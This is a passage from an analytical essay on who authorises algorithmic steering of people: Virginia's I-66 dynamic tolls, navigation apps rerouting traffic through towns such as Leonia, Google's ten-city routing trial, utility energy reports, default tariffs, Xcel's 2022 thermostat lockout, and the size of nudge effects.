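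The private operator's speed requirement looks much like the state's, but an operator that wants revenue can satisfy it at a different price. Suppose that each extra dollar of toll deters 100 drivers an hour:

| Toll | Paying drivers per hour | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1,400 | $8,400 |
| $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| $12 | 800 | $9,600 |

If the lanes have room for 1,400 paying drivers an hour at the required speed, an operator trying to move as many people as possible would charge $6. An operator maximizing revenue would charge $10, leaving 400 more drivers an hour in the free lanes, where they slow everyone else. If more carpools and buses left room for only 800 paying drivers, both operators would charge $12. The speed requirement sets only a lower limit on the toll, so it would not prevent the $10 charge in the first case.

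*Modeling Toll Lanes and Dynamic Pricing Control* (2015) cites one method that maximizes toll revenue while keeping the toll lane flowing freely, and separate work showing that prices set for overall welfare are more efficient than prices set for revenue. Jin and colleagues instead aim to keep traffic flowing freely while getting as many vehicles as possible through the toll lanes, which lowers the price when there is room.

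The private lanes seem to have room for more cars. WTOP's *Reliability in Motion* (2025), a sponsored article promoting them, gives average peak speeds of 68 miles per hour in the toll lanes and 50 in the free ones. The operator only has to maintain 55, so a lower toll could probably move more people. One would expect this from a company that earns money from tolls, but it doesn't prove that the operator is maximizing revenue. An operator might also keep a margin because traffic can break down suddenly, and an average can hide slower stretches.

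The state also has a financial interest in the tolls. The Commonwealth Transportation Board's *I-66 Inside the Beltway Financing to Support Long Bridge* (2026) sets out a plan to borrow just over $500 million against them to help pay for a new rail bridge over the Potomac. Debt payments will come after the costs of running the tolls but before the annual payment for local transit and carpool projects. Once the loan closes, which the board expects in March 2027, VDOT will have a reason to resist lowering tolls even when traffic would still move fast enough at the lower price.

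### Whether paying is consenting

Caudill defended the tolls by pointing out that solo drivers previously couldn't use the road at rush hour at all, so now "people are given a choice." The argument is good as applied to those drivers, because they see the price and can turn it down, which leaves them with the same options as before. That is much closer to individual consent than anything drivers have at a traffic signal.

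It works less well for people who used to drive in the express lanes for free. Burns reported for the radio station WMAL that the tolled hours were longer than the old carpool hours, so some solo drivers began paying for trips that had been free. Hybrid drivers lost an exemption in 2017, and two-person carpools lost theirs in 2022. These drivers can still refuse to pay, but only by giving up trips in the lanes that they used to make for free.

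Drivers can refuse a toll more easily when a good free road runs parallel. Inside the Beltway, as Dawid explains in *Capitalism at Work on an Interstate Highway* (2018), the toll covers every lane in the peak direction, so a solo driver who won't pay has to take another road, such as Route 50 or Route 29, or travel at another time. WTOP reported in 2020 that VDOT's data showed morning traffic on both routes moving faster than the year before, which is some evidence that the tolls had not ruined the alternatives.

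The argument that drivers consent to the tolls is stronger on the private section, where the free lanes run beside the toll lanes. If the sponsored figures are right, peak speeds in the free lanes rose from 31 miles per hour to 50, so drivers who refuse to pay are better off than before the toll lanes opened. But the company benefits when the free lanes are slow, because drivers then have more reason to pay. If the free lanes are supposed to make paying voluntary, someone other than the company has to be responsible for keeping them usable.

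Consent also depends on knowing how much time the toll will save. *Meet Virginia's Newest Variable Toll Lanes* (Ionescu, 2022) reports that drivers see the price about two miles before they have to choose, which gives them around two minutes at highway speed. A driver can agree to the price but be wrong about the time saved, for example by paying $20 expecting to save half an hour and saving three minutes.

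### Approving a rule without approving a price

Drivers' individual choices can't authorize a tolling scheme, because it also affects people who never pay, so the authority has to come from the state. Sweden's parliament wrote the amounts of Stockholm's congestion charge into law, and an appointed board set the amount in New York. In Virginia, no one chose the amount of the express-lane toll, because an algorithm resets it every few minutes.

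The Code of Virginia's *Tolls for use of Interstate System components* lets the Commonwealth Transportation Board charge tolls "in amounts established by the Board." In December 2015 the board, whose members the governor appoints, voted unanimously for tolls "at such rates as are necessary to comply with federal law." The legislature later required its own approval for tolls on free lanes, but the Code of Virginia's *Limitation on tolling* exempts existing carpool lanes. Legislators negotiated over the I-66 project in 2016. Transport Topics' *Virginia Gov. Terry McAuliffe, Legislators Agree on I-66 Proposal* quotes a dissenting delegate, Bob Marshall, as saying "the people should decide," and reports an expected average toll of $6 per trip for solo drivers.

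Approving a formula is not unusual. Legislatures set income tax rates without knowing what anyone will owe. A fixed toll would also be too low on some mornings and too high on others. The forecast was good as well. The simple average of the 2018 morning and afternoon tolls is $6.37. If approving a rule means accepting its typical results, Virginia's officials knew roughly what they were approving.

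People were angry about the extreme tolls, and an average of $6 gives a legislator almost no idea whether the toll will ever reach $40. Boston's school officials had a similar problem when they approved goals before seeing any start times. Before approving a pricing rule, a legislature could ask for simulated tolls on an ordinary day and on a very bad one, along with the number of drivers who would face each price. Its approval would then cover the extremes as well, because legislators would have seen them.

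A legislature could also limit the toll. The Maryland Transportation Authority holds public hearings on minimum and maximum toll ranges. But a cap can lead to congestion. *Dynamic Tolling Done Right* (Dawid, 2018) contrasts I-66 with Seattle's I-405, where tolls had a cap and the lanes failed the 45-mile-per-hour standard. When a toll reaches its cap and drivers keep coming, the operator has to let the lanes slow down or shut out solo drivers, including those willing to pay more.

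They also need to decide who may change the rule's settings. According to the Thomas Jefferson Institute, VDOT adjusted the algorithm in late 2018 to aim for a somewhat lower speed. That suggests the department had been aiming higher than federal law required, although the board had authorized only the rates "necessary" to comply. Read literally, that word limits the toll. A driver who wanted to argue that $40 was more than necessary would have to know the speed target, which the toll sign doesn't show.

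## Navigation apps that redirect traffic

Navigation apps help determine which streets carry a city's through traffic, but no public body votes on the routes they recommend. Virginia's transportation board, by comparison, approved the I-66 tolls before drivers had to pay them. Drivers choose to use Google Maps or Waze, both owned by Google, and can ignore the advice. But people who live along the recommended streets get the traffic whether or not they use an app.

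### From phones to a route

Navigation apps estimate congestion on each road by combining the speeds and locations of their users' phones, according to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022). For example, if several phones take two minutes to cover half a mile, traffic there is moving at 15 miles per hour.

Google forecasts traffic by combining live conditions with past patterns, because a driver may not reach a road for another half hour, when speeds may have changed. Google gives the example of a Northern California freeway where traffic typically moves at 65 miles per hour between 6 and 7 a.m., but at only 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Some of the historical data comes from governments, according to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026).

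To rank routes, the software treats the map as a network of junctions joined by road segments, each with a predicted travel time. Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses*, describe the standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm. The software stores the best time it has found so far from the start to each junction. It repeatedly takes the closest junction it hasn't yet processed, *u*, and checks whether going through *u* is a quicker way to reach each neighboring junction, *v*:

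best time to *v* = min(old best time to *v*, best time to *u* + time from *u* to *v*).

If the old best time to *v* is 15 minutes, and a driver can reach *u* in 8 minutes and *v* 5 minutes later, the new best time is 13. When traffic changes, the time from *u* to *v* depends on when the driver reaches *u*. The method can fail in this case, because reaching a junction sooner might mean hitting a jam that a later driver would miss. It still works if waiting never gets a driver to the destination earlier, which is normally true on real roads.

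During the trip, the app keeps updating its estimates and may suggest a new route if congestion ahead would add much time. The software minimizes the user's travel time without accounting for the delay the user causes everyone else.

### How faster routes can slow a town

Suppose 1,000 commuters an hour take a main road to a bridge, a 30-minute drive. A route through a nearby town takes 20 minutes, and 300 residents an hour use the same streets for trips that also take 20 minutes. Each commuter who switches to the town route shortens the main-road drive by 0.01 minutes and lengthens trips on the town's narrower streets by 0.04 minutes.

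| Commuters through town | Main road | Town streets | Change in everyone's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| 80 | 29.2 minutes | 23.2 minutes | −320 minutes |
| 200 | 28 minutes | 28 minutes | +400 minutes |

The first commuter to follow the app through town saves ten minutes. The app keeps recommending the town until 200 commuters an hour are using it and both routes take 28 minutes, which is the user equilibrium. Every commuter then saves two minutes, or 2,000 in total, but every resident loses eight, or 2,400 in total. Total time would be lowest with 80 commuters in town, but the app keeps sending more because the next commuter can still save about six minutes.

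Popular apps also have to predict the effects of their own advice. If an app sends 500 commuters through town because the latest measurements show a 20-minute trip, the added traffic could make the trip take 40 minutes, while the main road takes only 25. An app that relied only on current speeds would then send them all back to the main road.

A mistake in the map can have similar effects. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages couldn't leave home.

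### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough of about 9,000 people a mile west of the George Washington Bridge. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades, but WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that the police chief blamed apps such as Waze for steering thousands of cars a day into town. Some residents said they couldn't get out of their driveways in the morning, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018).

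In January 2018 the borough of Leonia closed about 60 streets at rush hour to drivers who neither lived nor had business in town. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail, according to *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), an opinion by the judge who heard the legal challenge.

Planetizen (2018) reports that the closures calmed traffic and that young parents were among their strongest supporters. But small businesses complained of losing customers, and residents found it hard to have visitors. The Press Group's *Leonia road closures called ‘legally invalid’* describes neighbors' complaints that the closures caused "choking traffic" that made it hard to leave driveways, the same problem Leonia's residents had complained about. The nearby city of Englewood sent a lawyer to object, according to The Press Group's *Street fight moves back to court room*.

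Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia every day, sued the borough, and the state's transportation department joined the case. On August 30, 2018, Judge Peter Bariso struck down the closures because they affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia did not have the state's approval. CBS News reported that the judge also told the borough to take down its signs and notify Waze and other apps, which still showed the streets as off-limits.

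The borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If so, Leonia probably kept drivers out mainly through its signs and the maps in the same apps that had sent them there.

Leonia tried again that September, with ordinances covering about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them as invalid on their face, relying on a 1955 opinion by the attorney general. In March 2020 an appeals court reversed that decision because the law required the commissioner to review the borough's evidence first (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2020). The commissioner reviewed the evidence and rejected the ordinances again, and the court upheld that decision in April 2022.

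*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2022) gives the commissioner's reasons. Leonia had relied on a 1998 study, its engineer had not certified the plan, and the closures would create new hazards. The state's traffic counts also indicated that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge did not cause Leonia's rush-hour problems.

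The state's traffic counts weaken the case for using Leonia as the standard example of a town overrun by apps. They also conflict with studies that police cite in Fox 5 NY's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*, which showed that more than 2,000 vehicles often passed through town from a single highway exit. The court's opinion doesn't date the state's counts, and the pandemic had changed commuting by the time of the commissioner's final decision in October 2020. No app company was a party to the case, so the courts never considered whether a provider needs permission to send traffic down a street.

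### Giving the apps better data

Fremont, California, joined a Waze program in which cities report closed roads and new signs and receive anonymous traffic data in return. KALW (2017) reports that after city staff told Waze about one new sign, the app quickly stopped sending drivers to that spot. Google Maps took more than three months to recognize the same sign, even though Google already owned Waze.

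This kind of exchange helps a city publicize a restriction it has the power to impose. It wouldn't have saved Leonia's closures, which the state had to approve, and it doesn't require the provider to send less traffic down a street open to everyone.

Providers can also fail to follow clearly legal restrictions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers* describes apps that sent drivers down streets reserved for cyclists and residents' cars. Both companies said they would update their data. The city's records may have been part of the problem, since it was unclear how many of these streets Berlin had.

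A city can also influence the apps by slowing some roads, because the apps rank slower roads lower. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) tests lower speed limits on major roads. In its simulations, a 40% cut in Rome spread traffic away from the ring road. In New York and San Francisco, where drivers depend on a few bridges, cuts of more than half increased travel times disproportionately. Lower limits are a crude tool because they slow every driver on the road, including those without an app, and shift traffic onto other people's streets.

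### What happens as more drivers use apps

Providers can point to time savings for their users. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, found that the app reduced travel time by an average of 6.5% for all its users and 12.5% for those it rerouted, but these averages don't include other drivers.

According to City Monitor, simulations by Alexandre Bayen's team showed that drivers who took shortcuts clogged minor roads while the main roads stayed congested. In Los Angeles, about 75% of app users spent more than four minutes of each hour on local roads, while over 70% of other drivers spent less than four. City Monitor also cites British research which found that, for each mile a vehicle travels, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on minor roads than on major ones.

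In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated rush hour in three Italian cities to test what happens as more drivers use a navigation service. They used GPS data on real trips, and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In each simulation, a set share of drivers followed a service's routes while the rest chose their own, with small errors to represent imperfect knowledge. That share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The table compares the two extremes.

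| City | Fall in the number of road segments used | Share of emissions on highways and major roads |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | From 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | From 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | From 26% to 34% |

So apps moved traffic onto the main roads, the opposite of what Leonia complained about. This is probably because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical conditions and deliberately left out accidents and roadworks. Fox 5 NY reports that apps rerouted bridge traffic particularly during an accident or other disruption. The fastest route is usually a main road on an ordinary day, but when that road is blocked, the fastest route may be a residential street.

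The effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on the city and the service. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers used Google Maps, and at higher rates they could be about 2% higher than with no use. For Bing Maps, the best rate was 20%, and the increase could reach 9%. The simulation may exaggerate the harm from high adoption, because the simulated services didn't reroute drivers around jams their own advice had caused.

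### Routes chosen for a collective goal

An app can also rank routes by something other than the user's travel time. Modeshift's *Redefining what a map can be with new information and AI* reports Google's plan to make the route with the lowest carbon footprint the default when it takes about as long as the fastest one. Google decides how much extra time is acceptable, and most drivers would presumably keep the default because the difference is small.

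A route that saves fuel for one driver may not reduce fuel use across the city. In the simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, TomTom's eco-routing showed much the same emissions trends as the ordinary services, because it too planned each trip separately. Other routing goals can also shift the burden of traffic. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which scenic routing moved traffic from highways to parks, tourist areas and slower roads.

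To reduce congestion for everyone, the software has to account for the delay each driver causes others. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modeled a central router that gave varying weight to the social good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save drivers significant time collectively. Cornacchia and colleagues doubted that providers could reach the system optimum, because they can't force drivers to comply or predict who will. A provider can still move traffic toward that optimum, and Google has now tried this on real roads.

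### Google's ten-city trial

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten major U.S. cities. Google's researchers chose roughly 100 regularly congested road segments in each city and added a routing penalty in Google Maps for driving on them. This made the app more likely to suggest alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

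Suppose a driver's usual route takes 20 minutes and another takes 21. If the app adds two imaginary minutes to the usual route, it ranks that route as a 22-minute trip and recommends the other one, so the driver loses a minute. If the other route took 25 minutes, the app would still recommend the usual one. A driver's predicted loss can therefore never exceed the minutes added.

This works like a toll that exists only in the software. Drivers who follow the advice lose time instead of money, but no more than the difference in travel time between the two routes. In the earlier example, adding six imaginary minutes to the town route would stop the diversion at 80 commuters, where total travel time is lowest. The same method could protect a town from through traffic or send more of it there, depending on which roads the provider penalizes.

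Google switched the adjustment on and off for whole cities on alternating days. If it had instead picked individual trips at random, the comparison would have missed much of the benefit, because drivers on their usual routes would also have had clearer roads.

Fewer than 2% of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. A 0.35% increase shortens an hour's drive by about 13 seconds. That is tiny for one person but impressive given how few recommendations changed, and rerouting would cost far less than a new road. Google estimates that it could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city each year.

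A permanent change might achieve less, because drivers who notice the clearer roads may come back, as some seem to have done in New York. Alternating days give them little chance to do that.

The measured outcomes also leave out some of the people affected. In Atlanta, the adjustment moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. Drivers gained overall, whether or not they used the app, but people living beside those roads had more cars passing their homes. Figures on speed and fuel don't measure noise or the difficulty of crossing the street.

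Arora and Kreidieh don't mention telling drivers about the adjustment or asking the cities for permission. They also don't say how much time the diverted drivers lost. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, objected to the lack of consent.

The harm is small, since a minute is well within the error of any traffic forecast and drivers never had a guarantee of the fastest route. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because forecasting errors can help or hurt any driver, while the adjustment repeatedly worked against people whose commute crossed one of the chosen segments. They had asked for directions and had no reason to think that the app was designed to weigh their time against other people's.

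Google could have told drivers that the suggested route was a minute slower but would ease congestion. Some would have refused, reducing the benefit, but those who took the route would have done so voluntarily. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes paying drivers to take different routes, with offers based on their preferences and on traffic. In the paper's experiments, this cut congestion on highways and major roads by up to 11%. The payments would cost money, but drivers would know about the detour and could turn it down.

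### Who decides which streets carry the traffic

Providers' main defense is that using an app is voluntary and saves people time. Associated Press' *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving* credits the apps with saving time for millions of motorists, but says they also turn some neighborhood streets into escape routes from the highway. Cities answer that the residents of those streets never consented, and that elected bodies are supposed to set road priorities. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that mass use of the apps can even deny local authorities their role in coordinating individual drivers.

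The cities are right that a driver's consent covers only the driver. The 300 residents in the example lose eight minutes each even if none of them has installed the app. But living on a public street doesn't give anyone the right to keep other people off it, and Leonia's closures affected commuters and neighbors who couldn't vote in Leonia. That is a good reason to leave such conflicts to a government that is accountable to both sides, rather than to Google, which isn't accountable to either in that way. New Jersey took this approach by requiring the state's approval.

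Google could also act much more easily than Leonia. Leonia spent more than four years trying to restrict a few dozen of its own streets, and lost. Google changed how its app ranked about 1,000 road segments in ten cities, and nothing in its account suggests that it needed a vote or a permit. A closure is harsher than a recommendation, because drivers can ignore the app. But most of the people affected by the extra traffic aren't the drivers who get the recommendation, so they can't decline it.

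In the same road network, Google recommends routes to drivers, recommends signal timings to cities through Green Light, and supplies data for evaluating traffic policy. Aboudy Kreidieh co-wrote both Google's account of the routing trial and the Google Maps study of New York's congestion toll. Shared authorship doesn't make either result wrong, and few organizations have data this good. But if a city times its lights on Google's advice, receives traffic that Google Maps has rerouted, and measures the delays with Google's data, then the timings, routes and measurements could all miss the same problem on any streets where phones are scarce.

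Arora and Kreidieh hope that routing, cars and infrastructure will eventually work together. That would make independent measurements more valuable. A city can get some of these measurements cheaply by counting vehicles on the streets that receive diverted traffic. New Jersey's counts contradicted Leonia's account of its traffic, and a city could use its counts to check a provider's claims in the same way.

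## Energy reports, default tariffs and remotely controlled thermostats

Electric utilities can measure the effects of steering people more precisely than Google could in its routing trial. Drivers share the roads, so Google had to switch its adjustment on and off for whole cities. A utility can send letters to randomly chosen households or move them to a new tariff, leave their neighbors alone, and compare the meter readings. A nudging platform is software that sends messages or sets defaults for a whole population, measures what people do next, and helps the utility keep what works.

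Most households in these programs never asked to join, and many never reply to anything the utility sends, so someone has to decide how to interpret their silence.

### Letters about the neighbors

A home energy report is a one-page letter that compares a household's energy use with its neighbors' and gives tips for saving energy. According to J-PAL's *Opower*, the comparison group is 100 neighbors with similarly sized homes and the same type of heating. Opower, the leading provider, was regularly mailing the letters to 15 million households by mid-2015, according to *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016). Many utilities send them to comply with regulations that require a certain amount of energy savings each year. So a public authority approves the target, and the utility chooses how to meet it. Households continue to receive the letters unless they opt out.

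In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analyzed randomized trials of mailed energy reports covering 600,000 households. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 2.0%. A utility would have to raise prices by 11 to 20% to get the same cut in the short run. The average American home used about 31 kilowatt-hours a day in the summer of 2011, so a 2% cut saves roughly as much electricity each day as a 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours.

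Those early results overstated later savings. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott compared 111 Opower trials covering 8.6 million households and found that predictions from the first ten sites were substantially higher than the savings at the next 101. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and utilities usually started with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Randomization gave an unbiased estimate for the households in each trial, but it couldn't correct for which utilities chose to take part.

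The savings also fade if the letters are infrequent. In a Minnesota trial with 80,000 households, Allcott found that the effect of quarterly letters shrank in the months between them and grew again when the next one arrived. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households reacted within days of each of the first few reports and then returned toward their old habits. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings faded much more slowly. The effects of other programs may not last as well. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019), who pooled trials of many ways to promote household action on climate change, found no evidence of sustained benefits once a program ended.

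### What recipients would pay

A meter can show that a household used less gas, but not whether the people there were happy to use less. Allcott and Kessler therefore measured the letters' value to about 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, participants earned about $94,400 a year on average, so they were fairly well off.

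After one winter of letters, the researchers offered each household a list of choices between checks of various sizes and another winter of letters. The answers determined whether the household received a check, more letters or both, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. People could also put a negative value on the letters by giving up money to stop them.

The average household would pay just under $3 for a second year of letters, but 34% valued the free letters at zero or less. On average, households valued the letters at only 54% of what they saved on energy. If the letters were worth $3, households saved about $5.50 on gas, but about $2.50 of that was offset by burdens such as paying for insulation, spending time adjusting thermostats, living in colder rooms and feeling guilty.

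Allcott and Kessler treat guilt as a kind of tax. Suppose two households each save $10 on gas. One learned from the letter that its water heater was set too high, and loses nothing by turning it down. The other keeps the living room cold because it is ashamed of using more than the neighbors. The meter readings improve equally in both homes. Unlike a congestion toll, which raises money for trains, a "moral tax" changes behavior without raising any money.

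Allcott and Kessler estimated that the second year of letters was worth 49 cents per household, after counting their cost and the benefits to everyone else of lower energy use. The usual method, which ignores the recipients' own costs, overstated the gain by a factor of six. In the published version, Allcott and Kessler (2019) estimate that such evaluations might overstate the benefits of home energy reports by $620 million overall.

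The program still had a net benefit, and a letter is easy to throw away. Mailing it only to people who request it would probably reach too few of them to do much better. A utility could more easily print an opt-out code on every letter, which would at least help the third who would rather not get one. Allcott and Kessler instead suggest using software to predict which households would benefit and mailing only to them.

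### A default tariff in Sacramento

Unlike a letter, which can only persuade, a tariff changes what people pay. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) studied an experiment by the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which serves about 530,000 homes in California. Wholesale electricity there usually cost less than $60 per megawatt-hour but could exceed $1,000 at critical peaks. Households paid the same price at every hour, so they had no financial reason to use less on the few hot afternoons for which utilities build extra power plants.

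The utility tested two new tariffs in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The table gives approximate prices per kilowatt-hour for a household's first 700 kilowatt-hours each month.

| Tariff | Ordinary weekdays, 4–7 p.m. | Twelve "event" days each summer, 4–7 p.m. | All other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9–10 cents | 9–10 cents | 9–10 cents |
| Time-of-use | 27 cents | 27 cents | 8.5 cents |
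| Critical-peak | 8.5 cents | 75 cents | 8.5 cents |

A home drawing 2.5 kilowatts throughout a three-hour event would pay about $5.60 on the critical-peak tariff, compared with about 75 cents on the standard one. The utility announced each event at least a day ahead.

The utility randomly invited some households to join one of the tariffs and told others that it would enroll them unless they objected. About 20% of those invited signed up. In the default group, more than 95% were on the new tariff when it began, and about 90% were still on it at the end of the second summer. The utility had made far more effort to persuade the invited households, which included two mailed packets, a door hanger and a two-month phone campaign. It sent the default group one packet and a reminder postcard.

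Fowlie and colleagues then compared electricity use with that of a control group. These are the average reductions in kilowatts between 4 and 7 p.m. on event days.

| Households | Critical-peak | Time-of-use |
|---|---|---|
| Those who signed up | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Those enrolled by default | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Everyone invited, including those who declined | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Everyone assigned to the default, including those who left | 0.31 | 0.13 |

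Volunteers cut much more per home, but the default reached so many more homes that it saved more in total.

### Households that never chose

The default group contained two kinds of people: those who would have signed up anyway and those who simply did nothing. The utility couldn't tell them apart, but because it had assigned households at random, the first kind had to be about as common in both groups. They made up roughly 21% of the households on the critical-peak tariff by default. If *p* is the average cut among the passive households, then

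0.33 = 0.21 × 0.66 + 0.79 × *p*,

so *p* is about 0.24 kilowatts. People who never chose the tariff still responded to it, by a bit more than a third as much as the volunteers.

Their response grew in the second summer, while the volunteers' shrank. Fowlie and colleagues interpret this as people getting used to the new prices. Some learned from high bills, though. Households that had received a bill at least 20% higher than before the program made larger cuts the next year. They seem to have considered the new prices only when that bill arrived, although such consideration ought to come before consent.

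Staying on the tariff is also poor evidence that a household judged it worthwhile. Fowlie and colleagues used earlier meter readings to calculate which households would pay less without changing how they used electricity. About half would save on the critical-peak tariff and a third on the time-of-use tariff, but these households were hardly more likely to take part than the rest. Among those who opted out, 48% of those leaving the critical-peak tariff and 60% of those leaving the time-of-use tariff would have saved money by staying.

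Fowlie and colleagues think most people weren't paying attention, and that this was reasonable. They estimate that working out the better tariff was worth $3 to $14 over the two years at the low end, and $24 to $31 at the high end. Many sensible people wouldn't study their hourly electricity use for that amount. Some may also have taken the default as a recommendation from a utility they trusted. The 90% retention rate therefore doesn't show that 90% of customers approved of the tariff.

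A survey at the end of the trial is better evidence. Almost 90% of respondents on the new tariffs were satisfied, compared with 80% of those on the standard one, and under 7% disagreed that they wanted to keep their plan. Only 26% of the default group responded, and the people who had ignored every earlier mailing were presumably the least likely to. Still, if the default had angered many people, some sign of it should have appeared.

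Asking customers first also costs money. Fowlie and colleagues estimated what each program would be worth to the utility if it were extended to all its residential customers for ten years. Enrolling customers by default would bring net benefits of more than $55 million for critical-peak pricing and $23 million for time-of-use pricing. With voluntary sign-up, critical-peak pricing would barely pay for itself and time-of-use pricing would lose money. A utility that refused to use defaults might therefore offer no time-of-use tariff, even to customers who wanted one.

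In 2018, more than 94% of American households paid the same price for electricity at every hour. Sacramento's utility and California's three large private ones have since made time-varying prices the default for most homes, while letting customers switch back. The case for this default is fairly strong where customers can easily leave and little money is at stake. The Sacramento trial provides weaker evidence about people in poor health, because it excluded households in medical assistance programs. High prices could endanger these people if they used less air conditioning on a hot afternoon to save money.

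### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On August 30, 2022, with temperatures in the 90s, thousands of people in Colorado were locked out of their thermostats when they tried to turn up their air conditioning. RealClearPolicy's *CO Utility Locks Customer Thermostats Amid Heat Wave* (2022) reports that the screens showed "energy emergency" and that customers could not set a temperature below 78 degrees. The lockout lasted for hours, and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

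Unlike the passive households in Sacramento, the 22,000 customers affected had signed up for a program, the utility Xcel Energy's AC Rewards. They received $100 for enrolling and $25 a year for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats on the hottest days. Xcel served 1.3 million electric customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed the emergency on an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. He told Denver7 that the program was voluntary and that customers agree to give up some control. But this was the first time in the program's six years that customers could not override the adjustment. Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's home in Arvada, said he had no idea the utility could lock them out of the thermostat.

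Xcel had a good answer to objections to the program as a whole. Participants had taken the company's money, and if the alternative was a blackout, a warm house was the milder burden. Only people who had at least agreed to something had to bear it, while a blackout would also have hit neighbors who had never enrolled.

The answer is weaker for the lockout itself, because agreeing to "we may adjust your thermostat" is quite different from agreeing to "you may be unable to change it in a heat wave." Xcel may well have had the contractual right to disable the override, but even a customer who had read the terms carefully in 2016 would have seen the override work for the next six years and expected it to keep working.

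The lockout also meant that the utility was rationing cooling rather than nudging residents to use less. *Nudging citizens through technology in smart cities* (2019) notes that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid." A utility's thermostat adjustment meets that test if residents can reverse it, which the lockout prevented.

A thermostat also sets the temperature for everyone in the house, though only one person signs up for the program. A guest, a child or an elderly parent has not agreed to it and may tolerate heat much less well than the account holder.

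Better enrollment terms could fix much of this. Xcel could state next to the $100 offer that in an emergency, the customer's thermostat may stay at 78 degrees or higher for several hours and the customer will not be able to change it. Some people would decline, but those who joined would know what they had agreed to. Xcel could also keep the override but charge for it, for example by taking back the $25 annual payment from anyone who used it during an emergency. A household with a sick child could then still cool its home, although Xcel could no longer count on every thermostat.

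Utilities still use plain requests. On August 7, 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78 degrees or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., turn off unnecessary lights and postpone using major appliances. The temperature was the same as in the lockout, but anyone could ignore the request. A grid operator therefore can't know in advance how many people will comply.

### How large nudge effects are

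The Sacramento default raised enrollment in a new tariff by about 75 percentage points, while home energy reports cut electricity use by 2% on average. Much of the argument over whether nudges work comes from averaging effects this different.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials on 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, and studies that find no effect often go unpublished.

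Removing one paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 6.4. In that paper, which the statistics blog Data Colada examined, telling shoppers that organic and regular bananas cost the same apparently tripled the organic share, from 25% to 76%. Shoppers could have seen the matching prices on the tags, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the control group.

A second dispute concerns a larger collection of more than 200 studies, which the psychologist Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues pooled in 2022. They reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how much people ordinarily differ from one another. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with a correction for missing studies, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting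 for publication bias*, the average fell to 0.04.

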